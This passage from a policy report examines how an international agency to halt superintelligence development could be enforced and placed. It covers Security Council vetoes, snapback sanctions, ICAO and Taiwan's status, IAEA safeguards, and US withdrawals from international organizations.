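| Syria's reactor | June 2011 | June 2011 | None |
| Iran, second referral | June 2025 | September 2026 | None, though snapback restored the old ones in September 2025 |

### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Council can move much faster when the great powers have already made a deal. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to strike the Syrian government. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted a timetable for destroying them on 27 September, and within hours the Security Council unanimously made the plan binding in Resolution 2118. A halt agency could expect similar speed if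 the United States and China agreed on how to treat a violator.

In Resolution 2118 the Council said it would impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but this required a new vote, which Russia could veto. Syria gave up its declared stockpile, yet chemical attacks continued. Russia and China vetoed sanctions over these attacks in February 2017. Later that year Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks.

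OPCW members then acted without the Council. On 27 June 2018, at a special session, they voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and it created a team to investigate. Until then, its own inspectors had determined only whether chemical weapons had been used. Russia objected that the decision intruded on the Security Council's authority, but it has no veto at the OPCW. After the team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017, the members voted 87 to 15 on 21 April 2021, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organization.

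The suspension did not punish anyone who had ordered an attack, but Russia could not stop the members from publishing an official finding of guilt. The members of a halt agency would need the same power, which they could write into the treaty at the start and use without a link to the UN.

### Counting the votes

A binding Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention does not count as a veto. A decision therefore needs the votes of four elected members if all five permanent members are in favour, or six if Russia and China abstain. Any seven members can also block a decision by withholding their votes.

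If inspectors found an illegal training run in the United States or China, that country could veto a Security Council resolution to impose sanctions, even if the other 14 members voted for it.

The accused country could not keep the subject off the agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In June 2026 the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting on Iran, with two permanent members opposed, the United Nations reported. Nine members can also call an emergency session of the General Assembly without facing a veto, as happened in February 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Assembly could then recommend sanctions against the United States or China, but no country would have to impose them.

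For a treaty member without a veto, the result would depend on whether a permanent member protected it. A halt treaty would presumably exist only because the United States and China wanted one, so at first neither would have much reason to shield a third country, leaving Britain, France and Russia as possible protectors. The Council would be much more likely to act than it was against Iran in 2026, but that could change over time. Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and vetoed the monitoring of them eighteen years later, and a halt might have to last longer than that. The superpowers could also have commercial reasons to protect a violator, for example if the illegal cluster belonged to an American company operating in the Gulf.

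Acting against a country outside the treaty would require the same votes but a different legal argument. The country would have broken no promise, so the Council would have to rely on its power to act against a threat to the peace, which does not depend on whether the country has joined the treaty. The Council has kept sanctions on North Korea although North Korea says it left the NPT in 2003. In 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which required all states, including those that had not joined the treaties on weapons of mass destruction, to pass laws to keep those weapons from terrorists.

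A similar resolution could require every UN member to observe the limits on chips and training. This would be the Council's most useful contribution to a halt, because no agency or coalition can bind countries that refuse to join. The best time to pass it would be when the treaty is signed, while the permanent members still agree.

### If the violator has a veto

The countries most able to build superintelligence can veto any punishment by the Security Council, and no relationship agreement could change that. Taking the agency out of the UN would not solve the problem. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, each superpower can apparently block a finding against itself before punishment is even considered. A halt agency needs penalties that can start without the consent of the accused, whether it is inside or outside the UN.

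The simplest option is to write automatic penalties into the treaty. Once the agency confirmed a violation, every member would have to stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to the violator, with no further vote. This needs no link to the UN. It would hurt even the United States, whose chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. But it would only cut off future supplies, so a government that already had enough chips for an illegal training run could finish it. The decision that triggers the penalties would also have to be made by majority vote or by independent experts, so that the accused could not block it.

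Suspending a violator's rights needs no UN link either. When Syria was suspended, it lost its vote but not its duties, so inspectors could keep working there, an arrangement worth copying. Losing a vote would matter more in a halt agency, because its council would set the limits on everyone's computing. Still, a government that believed it was about to build superintelligence would hardly stop just to keep its vote. And if the council had only two members and decided by consensus, neither could suspend the other.

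A snapback clause is more promising because it could make penalties against a superpower legally binding on almost every country. When the treaty took effect, the Security Council would adopt a list of penalties and suspend them. If the agency reported a violation, the penalties would begin after, say, seven days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. If the United States were the violator, it would need nine votes to keep them suspended, and China could veto the resolution. The United States could likewise veto a resolution protecting China.

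The agency would not have to be part of the UN for this to work. The Iran deal was an arrangement among seven countries and the European Union, and the Council attached snapback to it by resolution. A club could get the same for a halt if none of the five permanent members vetoed the resolution. That might be difficult, because the United States opposed any new authority for the Council at the Council's September 2026 meeting on AI, and both superpowers would give up much of their protection against sanctions.

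They would be especially reluctant if an accusation alone could trigger the penalties, as it could under Resolution 2231. The British representative said the process required only that a participant give notice of what it believed to be a serious breach. Under a similar clause, China could accuse the United States on thin evidence and then veto any relief. A halt treaty should therefore require a finding by the agency's inspectors before penalties begin, and the Director-General would send that finding directly to the Council. A formal UN link would help most here. The penalties should also end automatically once inspectors certify that the violation has stopped, because otherwise any permanent member could keep them in place forever.

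Two other defects of Resolution 2231 are easy to fix. The new clause should have no expiry date, so that no country could argue that it has expired, as Russia and China now do about Resolution 2231. It should also state whether a country that has left the treaty can still use it, because the United States' attempt in 2020 failed over that question. The halt agency should do the monitoring and fund it from its own budget, so that nobody could end it by vetoing a renewal. A superpower could still ignore the penalties, as Russia and China have done over Iran. But companies in third countries that sold chips to the violator would be breaking UN sanctions, which would probably deter many of them.

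Finally, a coalition could act by itself, as members would under the MIRI agreement. After Russia ended the panel on North Korea, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. The United States has promised a similar panel for Iran, though its ambassador did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

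Coalition members can also refuse to sell chips, which is generally lawful without a UN decision, though some trade agreements could complicate it. A refusal would work best against a country that could neither make its own chips nor buy them elsewhere. Countries that distrusted the coalition would be less likely to accept its findings, so it would benefit from evidence gathered by an agency with broad membership.

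### Force without the Council's approval

Both recent draft treaties would let members attack a suspected superintelligence project. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another (Article 2(4)), except with the Security Council's authorization or in self-defence against an armed attack. A coalition cannot authorize its own use of force, because Article 53 requires regional organizations to get the Council's approval for enforcement action.

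Many lawyers accept that a state may also defend itself just before an attack. A panel of experts appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed in 2004, provided the attack was imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response was proportionate. If the danger was more distant, the panel said, the state should take its evidence to the Council.

An illegal training run would fit this rule badly. The government behind it might not intend to attack anyone, and the harm might come from a system it had lost control of. Supporters of a strike could answer that a superintelligence would leave no time to respond, so self-defence should include acting at the last chance to stop it. Some governments and lawyers have made similar arguments about nuclear weapons, but most states have not accepted them. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Council, including the United States,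 unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter.

Members of a halt treaty could agree in advance to attacks on their own territory, since states may invite foreign forces in. But a treaty probably could not hold a government to its invitation after the government changed its mind. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter also prevail over duties under any other treaty. The data centres of a country that never joined would have the same legal protection whether the agency was inside or outside the UN.

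States use force without the Security Council's approval and often escape punishment. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018, and a Russian resolution condemning the strikes received only three votes. The United States told the Council that its strikes on Iran in June 2025 were collective self-defence. Iran calls them aggression, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes them as illegal. In either case, the United States could have vetoed any attempt by the Council to punish it.

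The strikes on Iran also show that force can disrupt inspections. They destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. But Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, and the IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. A strike on a data centre could likewise destroy thousands of chips and leave inspectors unable to find the rest. Such a strike against the United States or China could also start a nuclear war.

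## Civil aviation and Taiwan: who can join a UN agency

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN specialized agency, sets the safety rules for international flights. Taiwan is not among its 193 member states. A halt agency would want a membership as wide as ICAO's, but it could hardly work without access to Taiwan's chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

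### How ICAO makes rules

ICAO's treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), gives every member one vote in an Assembly. The Assembly meets at least once every three years, sets the budget and elects a Council. The Council adopts standards on matters such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control, with advice from a technical commission.

A new standard needs a two-thirds vote of the Council. It normally takes effect within three months unless a majority of all the members object, and no parliament has to ratify it. A halt agency could put its limits on chips and training in annexes that its own council could change the same way.

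ICAO's members can opt out of its standards, however. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or wants a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference, and the Council then informs the other members. This works in aviation because other countries can protect themselves. They have to recognize a foreign pilot's licence or airworthiness certificate only if it meets the minimum standards, so they may turn away aircraft from a country with lax rules. Countries could not turn away a superintelligence at the border, so a halt treaty would have to leave this clause out. It would also have to avoid any equivalent of the exemption for military aircraft.

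### What ICAO can do to a state that fails

Since 1999 ICAO has audited national aviation authorities to check whether each government has the laws, staff and procedures to supervise its airlines. If auditors find a serious gap and the government does not fix it quickly, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern".

ICAO published a warning about Thailand in 2015. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. In 2022 ICAO issued the same kind of warning about Russia, which had put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register although the Convention forbids dual registration. Western sanctions had already closed many foreign routes to those aircraft, so Russia had little left to lose and kept flying them.

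ICAO's formal penalties are limited, and it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft itself. The Council reports breaches to the members, and to the Assembly if the offending state does nothing about them. It also rules on disputes between members, and a member may not vote on its own case. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice or to arbitrators. If an airline defies the final decision, every member must close its airspace to that airline. A state that fails to comply loses its votes.

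Disputes can also take years. A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in July 2014. Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the ICAO Council in 2022. The Council ruled against Russia in May 2025, and Russia then appealed.

The airspace rule is still worth copying. A halt treaty could require every member to stop supplying chips and cloud computing to any company that defied a final ruling, putting pressure on the company as well as its government. The ban on members voting in their own cases would also prevent the deadlock that Scher and colleagues' two-country council risks. Both rules work best on countries that need access to foreign markets, as Thailand did. A government that thought it was months away from superintelligence would probably behave more like Russia.

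### Resolution 2758

The Republic of China's government retreated to Taiwan in 1949 after losing a civil war, but it kept China's seat at the UN until 1971. On 25 October of that year, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, recognizing the People's Republic's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelling "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and "all the organizations related to it".

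The Chinese foreign ministry's *China’s Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025) maintains that Resolution 2758 settled once and for all who represents the whole of China, including Taiwan. Taiwan's foreign ministry answered the next day that the resolution does not mention Taiwan or authorize Beijing to represent it, as Taiwan Today's *Taiwan denounces China for distorting UN Resolution 2758* (2025) reported. The United States also rejects Beijing's reading. In 2007 it issued a "non-paper", an informal diplomatic note, in which it held that Taiwan's status is not yet determined, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 and Limits on Taiwan’s Access*.

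On the wording alone, Taiwan has the better argument, because Resolution 2758 decides who represents China but not whether Taiwan is part of it. But winning that argument would not get Taiwan into ICAO. The Convention is open to UN members, while almost any other state needs the UN's approval and four-fifths of the votes in ICAO's Assembly, or 155 if all 193 members vote. Most governments recognize Beijing and do not want to anger it. The German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC’s Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* lists the one-state, one-vote system as one reason Beijing's interpretation has spread.

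The Convention also provides that a state expelled from the UN normally loses its place in ICAO. A halt agency should avoid this rule, because automatic expulsion would free a government from inspections just when other countries had most reason to worry about it.

### Taiwan's attendance at ICAO

Taiwan has attended one ICAO Assembly since 1971. In 2013, when its relations with Beijing were fairly good, it came as a guest of the Council's president under the name "Chinese Taipei". By 2016 Taiwan had a new president whom Beijing distrusted, and ICAO did not invite it. ICAO explained that Beijing had requested the 2013 invitation, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

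American support has not changed this. In September 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) wrote to the Council's president to urge that Taiwan be invited. Taiwan Today's *Taiwan calls for ICAO participation from sidelines of 42nd assembly* (2025) reported that Taiwanese aviation officials argued for participation at a press conference in Ottawa the same month. The United States and ten of Taiwan's diplomatic allies then spoke in favor of it at the Assembly, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 allies, U.S. advocate for Taiwan's participation in ICAO* (2025).

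Flights to Taiwan continue because its aviation authority follows ICAO's standards anyway. Taiwan's airlines need to land in other countries, and TSMC likewise needs foreign customers and machines, so Taiwan might well observe a halt that it had no part in writing. But a halt agency would also need to send inspectors into the factories to count the chips, and their access could not depend on an invitation that Beijing might allow one year and block the next.

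### How the IAEA inspects Taiwan

Taiwan also lost its place in the IAEA because of the 1971 vote (Defense One, 2020), but IAEA inspectors still check its nuclear material. Under a 1955 agreement, the United States helped Taiwan with civilian nuclear power and carried out the inspections itself. The two governments later transferred that job to the IAEA through a three-way agreement, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The IAEA circulated the terms to its members in *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1972), some months after the UN had expelled Taiwan's representatives. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the stronger inspections of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters, before most of the agency's members did.

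China can tolerate this because nobody has to treat Taiwan as a state. The IAEA calls it "Taiwan, China" and regards its dealings with Taiwan as non-governmental. The United States likewise conducts its relations with Taiwan through two nominally private offices. These offices signed a new nuclear agreement between the two sides, and the White House sent it to Congress.

The United States has also used its leverage to back up the inspections. An earlier safeguards agreement, which came into force in October 1969 (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement*, 1969), covered a research reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. In 1988 the United States pressed Taiwan to shut that reactor down.

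The same arrangement could work for chips. The United States, Taiwan and the halt agency would sign a three-way agreement, and inspectors would record every AI chip that left a Taiwanese factory. The United States would have plenty of leverage, since American companies design most of these chips and supply some of the machines that make them. But Taiwan would accept limits on its most important industry without a vote on them.

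Taiwan would also worry about who saw the inspection reports. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, they would go unfiltered to the Chinese government, which claims Taiwan and has long wanted to match its chip factories. Taiwan would probably insist on seeing the reports before they left the island and on refusing Chinese inspectors. The agency could accept both conditions if it needed only a reliable count of chips.

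### Taiwan's seat at the World Trade Organization

Taiwan is a full member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It joined on 1 January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", which the WTO shortens to "Chinese Taipei". The WTO's treaty is open to any state or customs territory that has full autonomy over its external trade, so the other members could admit Taiwan without deciding whether it was a country. Taiwan pays dues, has a vote and can bring a case against China.

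Taiwan applied to join the WTO's predecessor in 1990, but the members did not let it into the WTO until three weeks after China joined. Beijing could accept Taiwan's membership because China had joined first and because Hong Kong was already a member on the same legal basis.

A halt treaty could borrow the formula and open membership to "any state or territory that controls its own exports of AI chips". Several fisheries treaties similarly let Taiwan take part as a "fishing entity".

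### Which placement allows which workaround

Almost any agency could use the three-way agreement, because an agency can inspect a non-member if its own treaty permits it and the non-member agrees. Membership as a territory is more sensitive. Specialized agencies can have territories as members. Hong Kong and Macao are members of one, the World Meteorological Organization, but with Beijing's consent and as parts of China, terms Taiwan would refuse. The WTO, which Taiwan belongs to, is not a specialized agency, but the UN lists it among its related organizations, so a link to the UN does not by itself keep Taiwan out.

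| Placement | Inspections under a three-way agreement | Membership as a territory |
|---|---|---|
| UN specialized agency | Possible | Legally possible, but probably only on Beijing's terms |
| Autonomous treaty organization | Possible, as at the IAEA | Possible if the treaty provides for it and China agrees, as at the WTO |
| Club body with China | Possible | Possible if China agrees |
| Club body without China | Possible | Possible, under any name the members choose |

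China's opposition matters more to Taiwan's membership than whether the agency is part of the UN. Any agency that could halt superintelligence would have to include China, and China would have to accept Taiwan's status in it. The WTO shows that China will sometimes accept Taiwan as a member when it badly wants the organization to exist and gets its own seat first. If China refused, governments could leave Taiwan out of the inspection agency but still have it inspected under a three-way agreement, and give it a full vote in a separate group of chip-making countries.

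### The case for universal membership

Countries outside a halt could become havens for companies avoiding it, a risk already seen with chip controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

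Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that this makes up about a fifth of China's supply. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule restricting this. Exporters now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s, and to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The threshold is almost fifty times the 16 H100s that the draft treaties would leave unsupervised. The rule also depends on what exporters and data centres tell the government about their customers, whereas if Malaysia belonged to a halt agency, inspectors could check data centres there in person.

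Membership alone would not stop countries from serving as havens. Thailand was a member of ICAO throughout the years when its aviation authority supervised airlines badly. Small countries would need money and trained staff to keep a reliable register of chips, and a halt agency would have to provide some of that money.

The other argument is about consent, since a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten people everywhere, and a halt would deny everyone the benefits that advanced AI might bring. Governments would also find the limits easier to defend at home if they had helped to set them. This is probably not enough reason for the United States or China to hand over control of the limits, but it is a good reason to give other countries a real vote.

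### The case against it

Universal bodies can be very slow. On 6 October 2016, ICAO's members signed an amendment to enlarge the Council from 36 seats to 40. It needed 128 ratifications, and according to ICAO, Ecuador supplied the last one on 12 June 2026, almost ten years later. ICAO then scheduled a special session for November to fill the four new seats (*International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly*, 2026).

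That delay applies to changing the treaty. If the treaty let the council set the limits, a halt agency with 190 members could still tighten them within months, as ICAO does with its standards. Getting 190 governments to join would take much longer, so the treaty should start with far fewer.

The mismatch between votes and computing power is harder to deal with. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so. In an assembly like ICAO's, the United States and China would have two of the 193 votes, and countries with hardly any AI chips could form a majority on their own.

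Other ways of counting give somewhat different shares. Epoch AI's May 2025 figure of 15 percent for China was based on the performance of large clusters, so the lower figure does not show that China's share has fallen. Ownership is in one respect more concentrated than location. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though some of their chips are in other countries. Location matters most for inspections, because the government of the country where the chips are has to let inspectors in.

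American officials would also expect to lose votes. A speaker at the U.S.-Asia Law Institute called the UN a favourable arena for China, because most of its members are in the global South and tend to back Beijing. Those states might not side with China on a halt, which would limit Chinese companies too. But few American presidents would let those states decide how many chips an American company could run.

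### Reserving seats for the leading states

ICAO and the IAEA both try to combine open membership with extra weight for the countries that matter most. ICAO's Assembly must give adequate representation on the Council to "the States of chief importance in air transport", then to those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and then to regions that would otherwise be left out. ICAO lists ten, twelve and fourteen seats for these groups in the 2025 election. The United States and China are both in the first group.

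These seats carry no veto or extra votes. Adopting a standard took 24 of the 36 votes, so the ten leading states needed three others to block one. With 40 seats, adoption takes 27 votes, and the ten would need four others.

Even a leading state can lose its seat on the council. Russia lost its place in the first group in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, when it received 80 of the 86 votes it needed, according to FlightGlobal. It ran again in 2025 and fell short with 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to Gulf Daily News' *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*.

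The IAEA protects its leading states' seats better. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from each region not represented among those ten. In practice this fills 13 of the Board's 35 seats, and the General Conference elects the other 22. Russia has kept its Board seat throughout the war because the wider membership does not vote on it.

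A halt agency should follow the IAEA on this point. Otherwise, members angry at the United States or China might vote it off the council, and it would then have much less reason to keep admitting inspectors. ICAO's second group is also worth adapting into a set of seats for the suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines, which could include Taiwan if the treaty admitted territories.

Basing seats on computing power would reward governments for acquiring more of it. The treaty could avoid this by fixing the list of leading states when it is signed and reviewing the list only about every ten years.

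Even if the United States and China had reserved seats, the rest of the council could outvote them. The treaty could therefore require two majorities for any change to the limits, one in the whole council and one among the ten or so leading states. This would prevent countries without chips from imposing a change by themselves, without letting either superpower block one alone. Washington and Beijing would probably insist on a veto at first, but might accept the two-majority rule if other chip-producing countries made it a condition of joining.

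## United States withdrawals from international organizations

Reserved seats and a double majority might persuade the United States to join a halt agency, but they would not stop it from leaving. If it left, inspectors would lose access to most of the world's AI computing power. Since January 2025 the US government has left, or announced that it will leave, dozens of international bodies, many of them part of the UN. A government designing a halt agency might conclude that the agency would be safer outside the UN.

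### The memorandum of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 as non-UN and 31 as UN organizations.

These totals prove little, because they don't show how many bodies of each kind the United States had belonged to. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) puts US memberships of formal intergovernmental organizations at about 90 and finds only a handful of those on the list. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* counts 160 bodies that received American money in 2023. The United States has left 22 of them, which received about 4 percent of that money. Neither count separates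 UN bodies from the rest.

In *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jean Galbraith points out that most of the 66 are neither organizations nor treaties. The UN half is mainly offices and programmes within the UN, such as its Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The list also includes the UN University and the Chief Executives Board, which have no member states, so the United States has no membership in them to give up.

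None of the 31 UN entities on the list is a specialized agency, and the list does not include the IAEA, OPCW, ICAO or ITU. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence against housing a halt agency in the UN system. It is not evidence in favour of clubs either, since the non-UN half of the list includes the Global Counterterrorism Forum, an informal group the United States helped found in 2011, and an agreement against piracy in Asia.

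The United States belonged to thirteen of the UN's fifteen specialized agencies at the start of 2025. It has since decided to leave two, the WHO and UNESCO, and it had already left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in the 1990s. It has never formally left the IAEA, the OPCW or the World Trade Organization, which have looser ties to the UN. This is at most weak evidence in favour of an autonomous treaty organization, because the comparison covers few organizations and the IAEA and OPCW inspect American sites far less than a halt agency would.

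### Which dues the United States pays

A government can cripple an organization without leaving it if it stops paying its dues. In funding, too, the Trump administration has distinguished between organizations more by what they do than by whether they belong to the UN. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 included dues for the IAEA, OPCW, ICAO and NATO (Cogan 2025, *The Trump Administration Signals Major Reevaluation of U.S. Engagement with International Organizations*). It left out the UN's regular budget and several specialized agencies, but also the Organization of American States and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), neither of which is part of the UN.

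Payments followed a similar pattern. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) set out a plan to pay everything the United States still owed that year to the IAEA, OPCW, ICAO and ITU, half of what it owed to the Organization of American States, and none of the remaining $270 million it owed to the UN's regular budget. By 30 April 2026 the United States owed that budget about $2 billion, or 73 percent of all unpaid dues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

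The United States can pay its dues to a specialized agency or an autonomous organization while refusing to pay the UN. A halt agency should therefore avoid relying on the UN's own budget, as a subsidiary organ might have to. Voluntary contributions would be no safer. CSIS's *Opting Out* notes that when the United States stops contributing to a project-based programme such as the UN Democracy Fund, it has in effect left without giving notice.

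The UN's penalty for non-payment is weak against a permanent member of the Security Council. A country that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, which could happen to the United States in 2027. But Schaefer (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* that the United States would keep its Security Council vote and veto. A halt treaty should instead suspend a debtor's vote in the council that sets the limits on chips and training.

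Competition with China could give the United States a reason to stay in a halt agency. According to PBS News, American officials want more influence in UN bodies that set technical standards, such as the ITU, because China is competing for influence there. They might be equally reluctant to cede influence in a halt agency to China, at least while they still wanted a halt.

### Leaving the WHO and UNESCO

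The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress passed a joint resolution reserving the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations in full for the WHO's current fiscal year. Trump gave notice in 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it after taking office in January 2021, before the notice period ended.

Trump again gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO when he returned to office. The notification was made on 22 January 2025 and was to take effect on 22 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the WHO's members. When that day came, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the withdrawal was complete. The United States had stopped funding the WHO and recalled all American personnel during the notice year, according to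 HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026).

The United States left the WHO without paying its 2024 and 2025 dues of $260.6 million. *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Steven Solomon, the WHO's legal officer, called the timing and manner of the exit an "open question" for the members. They have to decide whether payment was a condition of leaving or only a debt, a question that Just Security traces to the wording of the 1948 resolution. At the end of July 2026 the WHO still described the American notification as pending before its governing bodies, although the money and staff had already gone.

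UNESCO's constitution lets members leave at the end of the calendar year after they give notice. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave, so its membership ends on 31 December 2026. This will be its third exit. It gave notice under Ronald Reagan in 1983 and rejoined in 2003, then left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023.

The United States also left the International Labour Organisation in November 1977, after the two years' notice that its constitution requires, and returned in February 1980. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals by all countries between 1914 and 2022, and about half of the countries that withdrew later came back. That is reassuring for most organizations, but a halt agency could not wait for a new president to bring the United States back, because the country might need only two or three years to build a superintelligence.

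### The suspension of 1982 and the arms control treaties

The IAEA is autonomous, but it was still drawn into a dispute over Israel that had nothing to do with how well it inspected nuclear sites. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the agency's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegates walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency. It returned in 1983 after receiving assurances that Israel remained a full member.

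A halt agency with a broad membership would face similar disputes, whether or not it had ties to the UN. Its treaty could reduce the risk by letting the conference reject a delegation's credentials only because the delegates did not represent their government.

An agency with few members would avoid many of these quarrels, but the United States has not stayed in arms control treaties outside the UN any longer than in UN bodies. These treaties resemble the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose more closely than UNESCO does, since that agreement takes its verification methods from START I.

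| Body or treaty | Type | Notice required | American exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | UN specialized agency | Two years | 1977; returned 1980 |
| UNESCO | UN specialized agency | Until the end of the following year | 1984, returned 2003; 2018, returned 2023; again on 31 December 2026 |
| WHO | UN specialized agency | One year, under the American reservation | January 2026; still before the WHO's members in July |
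| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Treaty with Russia | Six months | 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Treaty with Russia | Six months | 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty among 34 states | Six months | 2020 |

The United States had to give more notice to the three UN agencies than to its partners in the three arms control treaties. The drafters of any treaty can choose its notice period, so the longer notice isn't an advantage of UN status. But the two treaties with Russia ended when the United States left, while UNESCO and the ILO continued without it.

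von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that organizations usually survive a withdrawal, although the departure of a founding member makes collapse more likely. They also find that other countries are more likely to leave after a powerful one does. Britain left UNIDO in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017. If the United States left a halt agency, China would have a much stronger reason to follow than those eight did, because staying would mean keeping its own companies idle while American ones raced ahead.

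### The Palestine funding laws

UN status has one direct effect under American law. A 1990 act bars US funds for the UN, or any specialized agency, that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as member states. A 1994 act extends the ban to any "affiliated organization" of the UN that grants full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognized attributes of statehood. Both acts are still in force, according to Schaefer.

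UNESCO admitted Palestine in October 2011. The Obama administration opposed the admission but did not want to defund UNESCO. It stopped paying anyway, because U.S. law required it to and gave the president no power to make an exception. UNESCO lost about 22 percent of its budget, and the United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference two years later. The United States returned in 2023, only after Congress passed a waiver allowing it to pay.

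Palestine joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2018, which made it a member of the OPCW, but the United States kept funding the organization. One possible reason is that the OPCW is not a specialized agency, and the US government has apparently not treated it as an affiliated organization either. Another is that countries join the Convention by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General, so the OPCW never voted to grant Palestine membership. In 2025, the State Department planned to pay the OPCW's remaining $20.7 million in full, and it stated that its figures took account of any legal duty to withhold money.

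Most countries recognize Palestine, so it could probably join a halt treaty open to all states. If it did, and the agency were a UN specialized agency, the agency would lose its American funding. An autonomous treaty organization would probably be safer, but if its relationship agreement with the UN were as close as the IAEA's, some might argue that it was "affiliated" with the UN. A club with no ties to the UN would avoid the problem.

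Congress could also exempt the agency by name in the law it would have to pass anyway to carry out the halt treaty. One sentence would remove the risk, but it would be controversial, and senators who opposed the treaty for other reasons could use it to rally opposition.

### How the United States would join

A president could submit the halt agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are present. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 with 74 votes. The nuclear test ban treaty got only 48 votes in 1999, and the United States has still not ratified it.

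Congress could instead approve membership by an ordinary law, as it did for the WHO. That takes a majority in each house, although Senate opponents can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. Congress has also used this method for arms control, when it approved the 1972 interim agreement limiting Soviet and American missile launchers.

A president can also sign an executive agreement without asking Congress. This would be quick and might be enough for an incident channel or an exchange of information about large training runs, but it would probably be too weak for a halt. American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the country accepts militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments, and a halt would cover military AI. Congress would also need to provide money for the agency and require American companies to admit foreign inspectors.

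Congress might weaken the agency when it passes a law to carry out the halt treaty. The 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The same exception in a halt law would badly weaken the agency, because a president could claim that any advanced AI project was vital to national security and refuse to let it be inspected.

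All three routes are available whether or not the agency is tied to the UN. The United States joined the WHO, a UN specialized agency, by joint resolution, and the IAEA with the Senate's consent.

### How a president could leave

The US Constitution has no provision on leaving treaties or international organizations, and the Supreme Court has never settled who may decide. According to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*, some scholars deny that presidents have a general power to withdraw on their own, while others think long practice has established one. In 1979, members of Congress challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had needed their approval.

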